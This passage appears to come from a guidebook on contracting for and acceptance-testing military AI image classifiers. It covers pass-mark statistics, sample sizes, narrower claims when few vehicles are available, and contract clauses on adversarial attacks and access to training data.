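Requiring the lower bound to reach 80% puts the burden of a small test on the supplier, so a supplier with a good system gains from a larger one. If the contract requires only that the measured score reach 80%, a supplier with a weak system gains from a small test, because the system is more likely to pass by luck. Evaluators should report an interval along with the bound, because a system with 45 of 50 correct and one with 970 of 1,120 both pass, but the second result gives a much more precise estimate of how well the system will do.

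A buyer may not be able to get 37 vehicles of one type, especially if it is a foreign tank. The buyer can then accept a narrower claim, such as robust accuracy on the four vehicles available, and state in the contract that the result doesn't extend to other vehicles. To show 80% robust accuracy for the whole type with only four vehicles, the system would need to score roughly 90%, even with many chips of each vehicle and the same correlation of 0.1.

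The clause that specifies the attack needs the most care. Suppose a system classifies 90% of chips correctly under the attack named in the contract but only 75% under a stronger one with the same budget. It would pass the 112-chip test 91% of the time under the first attack and 0.2% of the time under the second. Changing the pass mark cannot correct for a difference that large. Naming one program with fixed settings also gives the supplier a reason to train against that program. A safer clause fixes the budget and the attacker's knowledge, lets the government's testers choose the method, and counts a chip as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack they try.

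Testers need the network itself to run such attacks. Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations work with the programme manager to write access to the developer's training data and trained parameters into the contract. Suppliers often regard these as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests that a programme could invite bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the buyer can compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing needed without it.
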